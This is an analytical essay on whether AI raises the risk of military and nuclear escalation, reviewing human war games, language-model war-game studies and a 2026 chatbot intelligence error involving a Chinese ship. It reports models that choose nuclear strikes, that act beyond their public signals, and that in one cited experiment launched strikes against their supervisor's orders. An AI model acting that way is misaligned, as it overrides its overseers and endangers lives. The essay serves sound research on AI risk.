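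The faster danger is the threatened state's response. A government might worry for years that a rival could find its missiles, then adopt launch on warning to protect them. Any false alarm would then leave it only minutes to decide whether to launch, even if the rival had never learned to find the missiles.

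## War games in which people face AI-equipped opponents

How a government reacts to a rival's AI depends on what its leaders believe the AI can do, and real crises offer little evidence about that. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that states have begun to bring AI into nuclear systems too recently for anyone to measure the effect on stability. Researchers have therefore studied how people act in hypothetical crises where one or both sides have AI. The results seem to conflict, since fast machines caused an escalation that players did not expect in a RAND game, but AI barely changed people's choices in later experiments.

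### RAND's game about machine speed

RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* used a war game to explore what happens when machines make some of the decisions in a conventional conflict. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, put the question this way in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020): "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" In the scenario, China is the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it. All four have AI and autonomous systems.

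Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used these settings to signal resolve. As with automated nuclear threats, giving up control can make a threat more believable, but it can also leave a leader unable to stop the weapons.

The conflict in the game went on to kill people, though Wong's team had wondered whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong said of the deaths, "It was a different game after that." The machines had escalated in ways that the players did not expect and could not manage. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in the game.

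One game can show that an outcome is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely that outcome is. Even if this scenario led to such an escalation only one time in 20, it could still happen in the first game. RAND also had no comparison group playing the same crisis with slower machines or none. Its study suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate, so misunderstanding may have contributed as much as speed. Because a war game uses no real weapons, its organisers also have to decide how the machines behave, and their choices may partly determine the result.

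RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that games played only once or twice are valuable partly because they show how players reach their decisions. The finding that players used autonomy settings as signals is of this kind, and it does not depend on how often the game would end badly if repeated.

### The CSIS experiment

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran a more controlled test in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with a total of 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a fictional state that had promised to defend its ally Orange against Purple. Green and Purple both had second-strike forces.

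CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Their briefings differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, and the other knew only that Purple had some AI.

1. In the first round, Purple and Orange were in a crisis over a maritime dispute. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
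2. Purple then fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. The attack killed up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four military advisers from Green.
3. Finally, Purple attacked both countries with conventional weapons, hitting Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The players did not know that Purple was following a script and would escalate whatever they did.

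CSIS's main finding was that different levels of AI capability had "no observable effect" on strategy. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. Players mostly saw the crisis as a contest between human leaders with software to help them.

The other main finding was that AI would change how states fight by leading them to choose targets in each other's military networks. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking the systems that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Those who did not know preferred to attack its weapons. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from outdated information and giving worse advice. But the difference in targets was not statistically significant, so this finding rests mainly on the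 players' discussions.

CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and only one produced a significant difference. In the last round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while the others chose a stronger conventional response, hoping that force would make up for what they did not know. CSIS suggests that a state could escalate inadvertently by testing a rival's capabilities to reduce its own uncertainty. But even if the briefing had made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result.

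The sample was also too small to rule out an effect on strategy. Suppose 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other would choose a certain response. With about 15 people in each group, a standard test would detect the difference less than one time in five. Players talked to others in their group, which made their answers less independent.

More importantly, both groups faced a rival with AI. The experiment therefore tested how much it matters to know the extent of a rival's AI, but did not compare crises with and without AI. CSIS acknowledges this and suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. These games are not enough to support its statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

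### Schneider's Taiwan Strait game

Jacquelyn Schneider, who also ran the war games about nuclear command systems, designed a game in which an AI weapon kills people. She directs the war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, report results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. (They also had language models play the same game.)

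The teams played senior American officials advising the president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026. Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group, whose crews were struggling to keep up. The commander asked permission to switch on a new AI system that linked the ships' defences and could either recommend targets or fire by itself. The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), said that full autonomy would make the defences 25 to 30 percent more effective by letting them engage targets faster. It listed the president's priorities, in order, as protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation.

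Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and others read 95 to 99 percent. How well the ships' crews had trained with the system also varied. Neither difference significantly affected the teams' recommendations.

In the second half, the president switches the system on regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the system fires on the militia boats and causes many Chinese casualties. Teams responded differently depending on what they learned next. Some learned that China was calling for calm and had withdrawn its boats. Others learned that President Xi Jinping had secretly said the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and that China was moving to control the island's airspace.

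The result supports the view that politics matters more than technology, but the comparison is uneven because an imminent move against Taiwan is a much bigger change than a different test score. The gap between the scores may also have seemed smaller to the teams than it looks. Even a system that is right 99 percent of the time has about an 87 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 200 assessments, so a cautious team might distrust either version.

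The game cannot show whether AI made the killings more dangerous, because no team played a version in which a human gunner caused the same deaths. Schneider's definition of a war game, given in an interview with the Hoover Institution, includes consequences, but in this game a team's first decision did not affect what happened next. This kept the teams comparable, but it left out what a more careful decision might have prevented.

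Schneider has kept running the game, with people playing either side. The journalist Joshua Keating joined a team playing China in autumn 2025 and described the session for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). His team learned that the system was 95 percent accurate and decided to use it only if a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, it malfunctioned and killed American service members anyway. All the groups in that session required human approval for each shot, however dangerous the crisis became.

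This caution is encouraging. The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence that human approval fails, but real systems can get past such a safeguard, as a Patriot launcher did in 2003.

Schneider argued in a December 2025 essay that AI could increase the risk of intentional, inadvertent and accidental escalation. According to the summary in the Hoover Institution's *AI and the Risk of Conflict with China* (2025), the war-game evidence she cites is that language models may be biased towards escalation. The results from her human players are much less alarming.

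Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that experts in another game, run by the Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security, concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused to. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which players face an attack that may come from an AI. In such a crisis, a government would also have to find out whether there was another government to negotiate with.

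### Why the results differ

AI had different roles in these games. RAND's players let machines act, and the machines' actions changed the conflict. In the CSIS games, Purple's AI was only a description in an intelligence report, and Purple would have made the same moves without it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, distinguishes tools that help leaders decide from systems to which they delegate the decision. She argues that delegation can make threats more credible but reassurance harder, because the other side may doubt that anyone can call the system off. On this reading, the RAND and CSIS results are compatible. People may react little to reading about a rival's AI, even though machines escalate once people let them act.

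The players also had different amounts of time. RAND's game was about speed. CSIS asked what the Cuban missile crisis would look like at machine speed, but the rival in its game waited between rounds for players to choose from a menu. Hoover's players had a planning horizon of one week, and Keating's team debated over coffee and bagels. The Hoover scenario describes crews who cannot react quickly enough, but the players were the crews' distant superiors. Nobody had to approve or reject a shot within seconds, which is when automation bias would probably matter most.

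Trust may also explain some of the difference. Keating's group was assured that the system was reliable but still wanted a person to approve each shot. This could be what Horowitz calls a trust gap, or reasonable caution about a weapon that had never been used in combat. By contrast, players in Schneider's earlier games about nuclear command systems readily trusted a secret cyber exploit. Players may find it easier to trust a technology that is meant to disarm an enemy than one that requires them to give up control.

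Officials who insist on human control in a conference room might trust the computer more when sitting at a screen, as Patriot crews did. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that AI weapons remain dangerous even with a person in the loop.

### An experiment to separate AI from speed

None of these games shows whether AI adds anything to the effect of having less time. An experiment could test this by giving teams the same crisis and the same false warning of an attack, and varying only the source that assesses the warning and the time the team has to respond. One group would get the assessment from human staff, another from a simple program with fixed rules, and another from an AI system. All three sources would use the same wording and have the same past error rate. The simple program is needed because any automated system might affect people the same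 way AI does.

The table contains invented results, to show how researchers could read them.

| Source of the assessment | Teams that retaliate, with 30 minutes to decide | Teams that retaliate, with 3 minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 10% | 30% |
| Simple program | 15% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | 60% |

When the staff are human, cutting the time to decide raises retaliation by 20 percentage points, which is the effect of speed alone. With three minutes to decide, replacing the staff with a simple program adds 15 points, which is the effect of automation. Replacing that program with AI adds another 15 points, and only this increase would be specific to AI. If retaliation were the same in the two bottom rows, AI would be no worse than older automation at the same speed.

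Deadlines would have to be real, with the crisis moving on if a team missed one. Some warnings would have to be true, so that ignoring every alarm also had bad consequences. Players would also need to practice with their source beforehand to learn how much to trust it.

Setting equal time limits would deliberately leave out one of AI's main effects, the change in how much time leaders have. A second version could let the AI teams receive their assessment earlier, or face a rival whose AI lets it attack sooner. Comparing the two versions would show how much of AI's total effect comes from changing the time available. To test for a flash war, researchers would also need live opponents, because a scripted rival like Purple cannot be provoked or calmed down. Each team would set rules for automated forces, which would then react to the other team's forces.

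In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also call for research into why AI escalates, after a game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed states. The main obstacle to such research with human players is the number of people required. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 45 and 60 percent in the table, researchers would need about 170 teams in each of those two groups, more than took part in all of Schneider's games about nuclear command systems. Testing individuals at a screen would be cheaper, but it would show more about how a Patriot operator behaves than about how a cabinet does.

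## War games in which language models play the leaders

Human war games need more players than researchers can easily find. League and Dawson point out that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play hundreds of games within hours. Games between models can also test whether the models tend to recommend force. A model with that tendency could make a crisis escalate even if the leaders it advised had weeks to think, so the danger would be specific to AI and unrelated to speed.

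### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, note that GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five without further training on people's ratings of its answers.

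A language model also acted as referee, writing up the results of each day's actions. Matlin (2026) warns in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that such a referee can itself cause escalation, because its wording determines what has happened in the simulated world.

In the Taiwan Strait game run by Lamparth and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the human experts, and their choices changed considerably with the scenario. This game had no nuclear options, but it is the only one discussed here that both people and models played.

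Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, but newer models did not necessarily do better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

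### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

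On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Neither saw the other's choices until both had moved.

The models picked their actions from an escalation ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value, but the models saw only descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a single tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap in value, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

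Payne also added random accidents. Any action on the nuclear rungs had a 5 to 15 percent chance of ending up one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games.

| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's 14 games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
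| Tactical nuclear use or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

(The 14 games count both sides of the game that each model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2 has the highest figure for all-out war, but it never chose that option. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. The final warning is one rung below all-out war, so any accident at that level leads to it. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

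Public signals poorly predicted the models' actions once a crisis became nuclear. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the nuclear range it usually went further than it had announced. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and Payne finds it alarming that no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of their choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

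A simpler explanation is the scoring. A side that made a concession lost territory to any opponent that did not, and the rules did not reward peace.

But the rules alone cannot explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them was slowly losing.

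### The 95 percent figure

Press coverage of Payne's games focused on one figure, 95 percent, but sources differed on what it measured. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the headline but quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), calls nuclear use "near-universal", and the headline of Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) mentions only use, not threats.

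The paper reports that both sides signalled nuclear use in 95 percent of games (20 of 21), and that at least one side reached the tactical level, 450 or higher, in the same percentage. The second figure is consistent with the lower percentages for individual models, which add up to 32 occasions on which a model reached that level. Since those occasions were spread over 20 games, both sides must have reached it in 12 games and only one side in eight.

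The label "tactical use" is less accurate because it covers everything from 450 upwards, including threats at 850 and 950 that involve no explosion. According to the paper, a side made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The headline figure may therefore be somewhat too high, but even if those threats came in three separate games that ended without a nuclear strike, at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, must have included one.

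### Deadlines and GPT-5.2

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had time limits of 12 to 20 turns. Half of these ended well before the limit because one side won outright, and in any game that reached the limit, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 changed more than the other models when it had a deadline, while Claude's and Gemini's average actions barely changed. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

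In a war game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Some of the deadline scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. The instructions for one included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the model read that its opponent planned to overthrow its government and that "all options must be considered".

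Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but some of his results suggest that the deadline mattered. GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the mineral contest, where the instructions did not mention them. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds, when the first-strike scenario had no enforced deadline.

A deadline of this kind is different from a short decision time. GPT-5.2 did not have to answer any faster on turn 15 than on turn 1, but it could no longer recover later, and its opponent could no longer respond. Its situation was closer to that of the German generals in 1914, who feared missing their last good chance to win, than to that of a leader responding to a missile warning. People might also gamble on the last turn of a game they were losing. No human group played Payne's game, so the results cannot show whether GPT-5.2's reaction is typical of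 AI or of anyone who is about to lose.

### The CSIS and Scale AI benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, reported much calmer results. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about the spread and control of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

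In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

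The answers often changed between runs, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the same model would recommend if asked again. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Changing the country made a large difference. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states rely more on nuclear threats than others. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect. It increased nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and made no significant difference for the other five.

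The benchmark has no human baseline either, so it cannot show whether 8 or 23 percent is more than experts would choose.

### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne reports a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues report a share of answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices across both players. If a model had a 5 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, at least one side would use them in 80 percent of games. With a 10 percent chance, at least one side would use them in 96 percent.

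Payne's models rarely chose 450 or higher. They did so 28 times before the final turn of a game and made only 42 choices on final turns, so the total is between 28 and 70 of about 650 choices, or 4 to 11 percent. That is higher than the benchmark's rate for nuclear use, even allowing for the threats it includes, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 95 percent and 2 percent.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up. A model in the benchmark gave one piece of advice and faced no consequences. In Payne's games, a model had an opponent, a history of earlier clashes and a score that rose when it escalated further than the other side.

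GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and in a third, which makes the effect of the set-up easier to see. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the last move of a fictional contest in which only their own side had nuclear weapons. Launching the weapons guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate.

| Set-up | What GPT-5.2 did |
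|---|---|
| Benchmark: one piece of advice, nothing to win | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in all 8 |
| Touchent's last move, with certain victory and no retaliation | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

This evidence gives little reason to call GPT-5.2 simply cautious or aggressive. But the set-up does not fully determine how a model behaves. In Touchent's English version, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing and never when its side was level or winning.

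League and Dawson suspect that escalation depends on the goal the AI is given. They had AI systems play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, describing their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. At first the players set their own aims, and they avoided war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so their explanation is more a hypothesis than a finding. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes another set of model simulations in which stalemates and pauses were the most common outcomes, whereas every match between rival models in Payne's tournament had a winner.

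In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that training data may explain why the models escalate. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and states publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. They also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war.

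Both explanations could be right. The training texts may supply the arguments for escalation, and the goal may determine when a model uses them. League and Dawson propose testing this with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing only whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu.

If the goal given to a model matters most, part of the risk comes from whoever writes the instructions. An official who told a model to win a dispute might get more dangerous advice than one who asked how to end it, without realising that the wording had changed the advice.

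### Making models less likely to escalate

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical training could make a model less escalatory. They reran a simplified version of the 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and played ten games for each change they tried. They scored the countries' actions from minus 2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear escalation.

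One change was to the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The others added short instructions or information to the prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
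| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but their final scores were about 40 percent lower with either the lowest temperature or the instruction to consider de-escalation. The ten games with no change included about six nuclear actions in total, while those with the de-escalation instruction had none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

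These effects are large for such easy changes, but they come from one small model. Lowering the temperature may have the opposite effect on another model, because it makes the most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model has two options and chooses a strike 30 percent of the time at temperature 1. A temperature of T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.5, the model would choose the strike about 16 percent of the time, and near zero it would almost never do so. But if it chose the strike 60 percent of the time at temperature 1, it would do so about 69 percent of the time at 0.5 and almost always near zero.

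A low temperature mainly makes a model consistent. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which probably explains some of the disagreement between their runs.

Telling a model to think first does not always make it less likely to launch a nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs when its side was already winning. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. The model's analysis in Japanese mentioned the moral cost of a nuclear strike more often, although the prompt did not. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language. The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than whether it reasons, which fits Elbaum and Panter's finding that an instruction about de-escalation worked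 better than one about balancing goals and risks.

Elbaum and Panter also applied each change to all eight countries at once, so each country became calmer and faced calmer opponents. In a real crisis, one state could not count on its rival to use the same prompt. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model because of its restraint, though the rules punished restraint. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so their results do not show how much a state would give up by using a calmer model.

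A rival could not easily check the prompt either. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

### Real time, newer models and human staff

None of these experiments put the models under real time pressure. Each game or questionnaire paused until the model answered, and Payne's deadlines were set in turns, not minutes. The results are therefore evidence about what models choose, but not about what happens when they choose faster than people can follow. Researchers could test both by running the crisis without pauses and comparing the same model with and without a delay before its orders take effect.

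Developers have also released more capable models since these studies. Payne expected his results to become outdated quickly, and more capable models could be either more cautious or better at finding reasons to escalate. Touchent's results already show how much models can differ when they face the same choice.

The biggest difference from real life may be that the models acted alone. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) argues that AI should support human judgement. A model would more likely draft options for staff officers, who would discard some and rewrite others before a leader saw any. If a model made a nuclear recommendation in 20 percent of cases and the officers rejected nine out of ten of these, such a recommendation would reach the leader in only 2 percent of cases.

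Staff could also make the advice more extreme. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 15 percent of the time, and each answer is independent. An official who wanted that recommendation would have a 56 percent chance of getting it at least once in five tries, and could then present it as the computer's advice. Matlin lists "decision laundering" among the ways that war games with language models can fail. A more careful official could treat the same five answers as a warning, because a model that gave inconsistent answers would be a poor basis for a nuclear threat.

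## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September. A language model's bad advice does little damage if the staff officer who receives it discards it, but in this case an analyst passed a chatbot's mistake on to the rest of the US military.

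### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst took intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest and gave it to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and reached the false conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

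Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes.

All of this comes from people whom CNN did not name. Four of them described the plan to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages of CNN's story in which two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said that aircraft were in the air. In those passages, only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

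Some news articles omitted these distinctions within days. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes both phrases to CNN's "sources" in the plural. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command with finding the error, but CNN reported that an analyst there had made it.

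CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

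A few days later three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", but it relies on press reports and so does not independently confirm the episode. The senators also wanted investigators to find out whether AI had caused other serious targeting failures unknown to the public.

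### How a wrong answer launched aircraft

The chatbot's error is the part of the story most specific to AI. The Maritime Executive describes it as a hallucination, the engineers' term for when a language model invents a fact and states it fluently. But the cargo is unknown, so the chatbot may instead have misjudged a real item, such as a pump or valve with both civilian and nuclear uses. Anyone who read the manifest could catch an invented item, but catching a misjudged valve might take an engineer, and human analysts make that kind of mistake too.

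The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. Officers are used to trusting reports in the standard format because someone has normally weighed the evidence before writing them. The format never proved that anyone had done so, but it took some work to produce. With AI, a report could look the same without that work. NORAD's test messages in June 1980 also had the same format as real attack warnings. The analyst's trust in the chatbot was automation bias, but the officers who acted on the report apparently did not know they were trusting a machine.

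The war may explain why they moved so quickly. The United States was fighting Iran, and nuclear components on a ship in the region would have seemed plausible and urgent. But a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only about 670 kilometres in a day, so unless it was close to port, American forces could probably have followed it while someone checked the report.

The formula for catching an error before a deadline assumes that checking starts at once. Suppose the ship was 48 hours from port and the error took two hours to find, on average. Officials who started immediately would almost certainly have found it. If they started an hour before the boarding, their chance would have been 39 percent. Nobody has made public how long the alarm lasted, so these times are invented, but they show that a slow crisis can leave as little time for checking as a fast one if officials start late.

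No common rule required anyone to check the report earlier. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. A basic standard would not be hard to write. It could require analysts to label AI-generated findings, attach the question they asked, and have a second person read the original manifest. Because chatbots will keep making some mistakes, such a standard would probably help more than a slightly better chatbot.

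### The Yinhe, 1993

American intelligence had made a similar mistake about a Chinese ship 33 years earlier, without AI. In July 1993 the United States told China that the container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and demanded that China either call the ship back or allow an inspection. China denied the accusation. American ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which waited in international waters for about three weeks because it could not enter its destination ports.

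In late August the ship docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi and Chinese inspectors searched the cargo with American experts present. They found none of the suspected chemicals. The United States accepted the result but refused to apologise. American officials said they had acted in good faith on several sources, all of which had proved wrong.

| | The *Yinhe*, 1993 | The unnamed ship, 2026 |
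|---|---|---|
| Suspected cargo | Ingredients for chemical weapons | Components for a nuclear weapons programme |
| American response | Demanded a recall or an inspection | Prepared to board |
| What exposed the error | A search of the containers | A closer look at the intelligence report |
| How long the error lasted | About six weeks, from 23 July to 4 September | Unknown, but it ended before the boarding |

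The comparison with 1993 does not make AI look uniquely dangerous. That earlier error persisted through weeks of Chinese denials, and correcting it took a physical search with a third country's help. In 2026, officials apparently did not need to see the cargo, because they had little reason to believe the identification once they knew it had come from a chatbot.

AI did reduce the number of people involved in the mistake. An accusation based on several sources normally passes through many people, each of whom can object. In 2026, the analyst could combine the sources, draw the conclusion and write the report with a chatbot and no colleague. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." But the United States was at war with Iran in 2026 and not in 1993, and that alone could explain why commanders prepared to board the ship instead of negotiating.

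### Whether a boarding would have led to war

The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident, a more cautious prediction than "almost started a war". An earlier boarding supports that caution. The newsletter article *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made parts that officials thought were meant for Iran's missile programme, and then let the ship go. No war followed, though the ship may not have been Chinese.

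China also showed restraint after a much worse incident in May 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said that outdated targeting databases had led planners to mistake the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts, but it did not retaliate with force.

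But China's navy is far stronger now than it was in 1993 or 1999, and a boarding can go wrong in ways that neither government intends, such as the crew resisting or a nearby warship intervening. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that someone would die in the boarding, and a 5 percent chance that China would use force if someone did. The chance of a clash would then be 1 in 200. That is too low to justify "almost", but it is still a large risk of a fight between two nuclear powers, especially over a cargo that a chatbot had misidentified.

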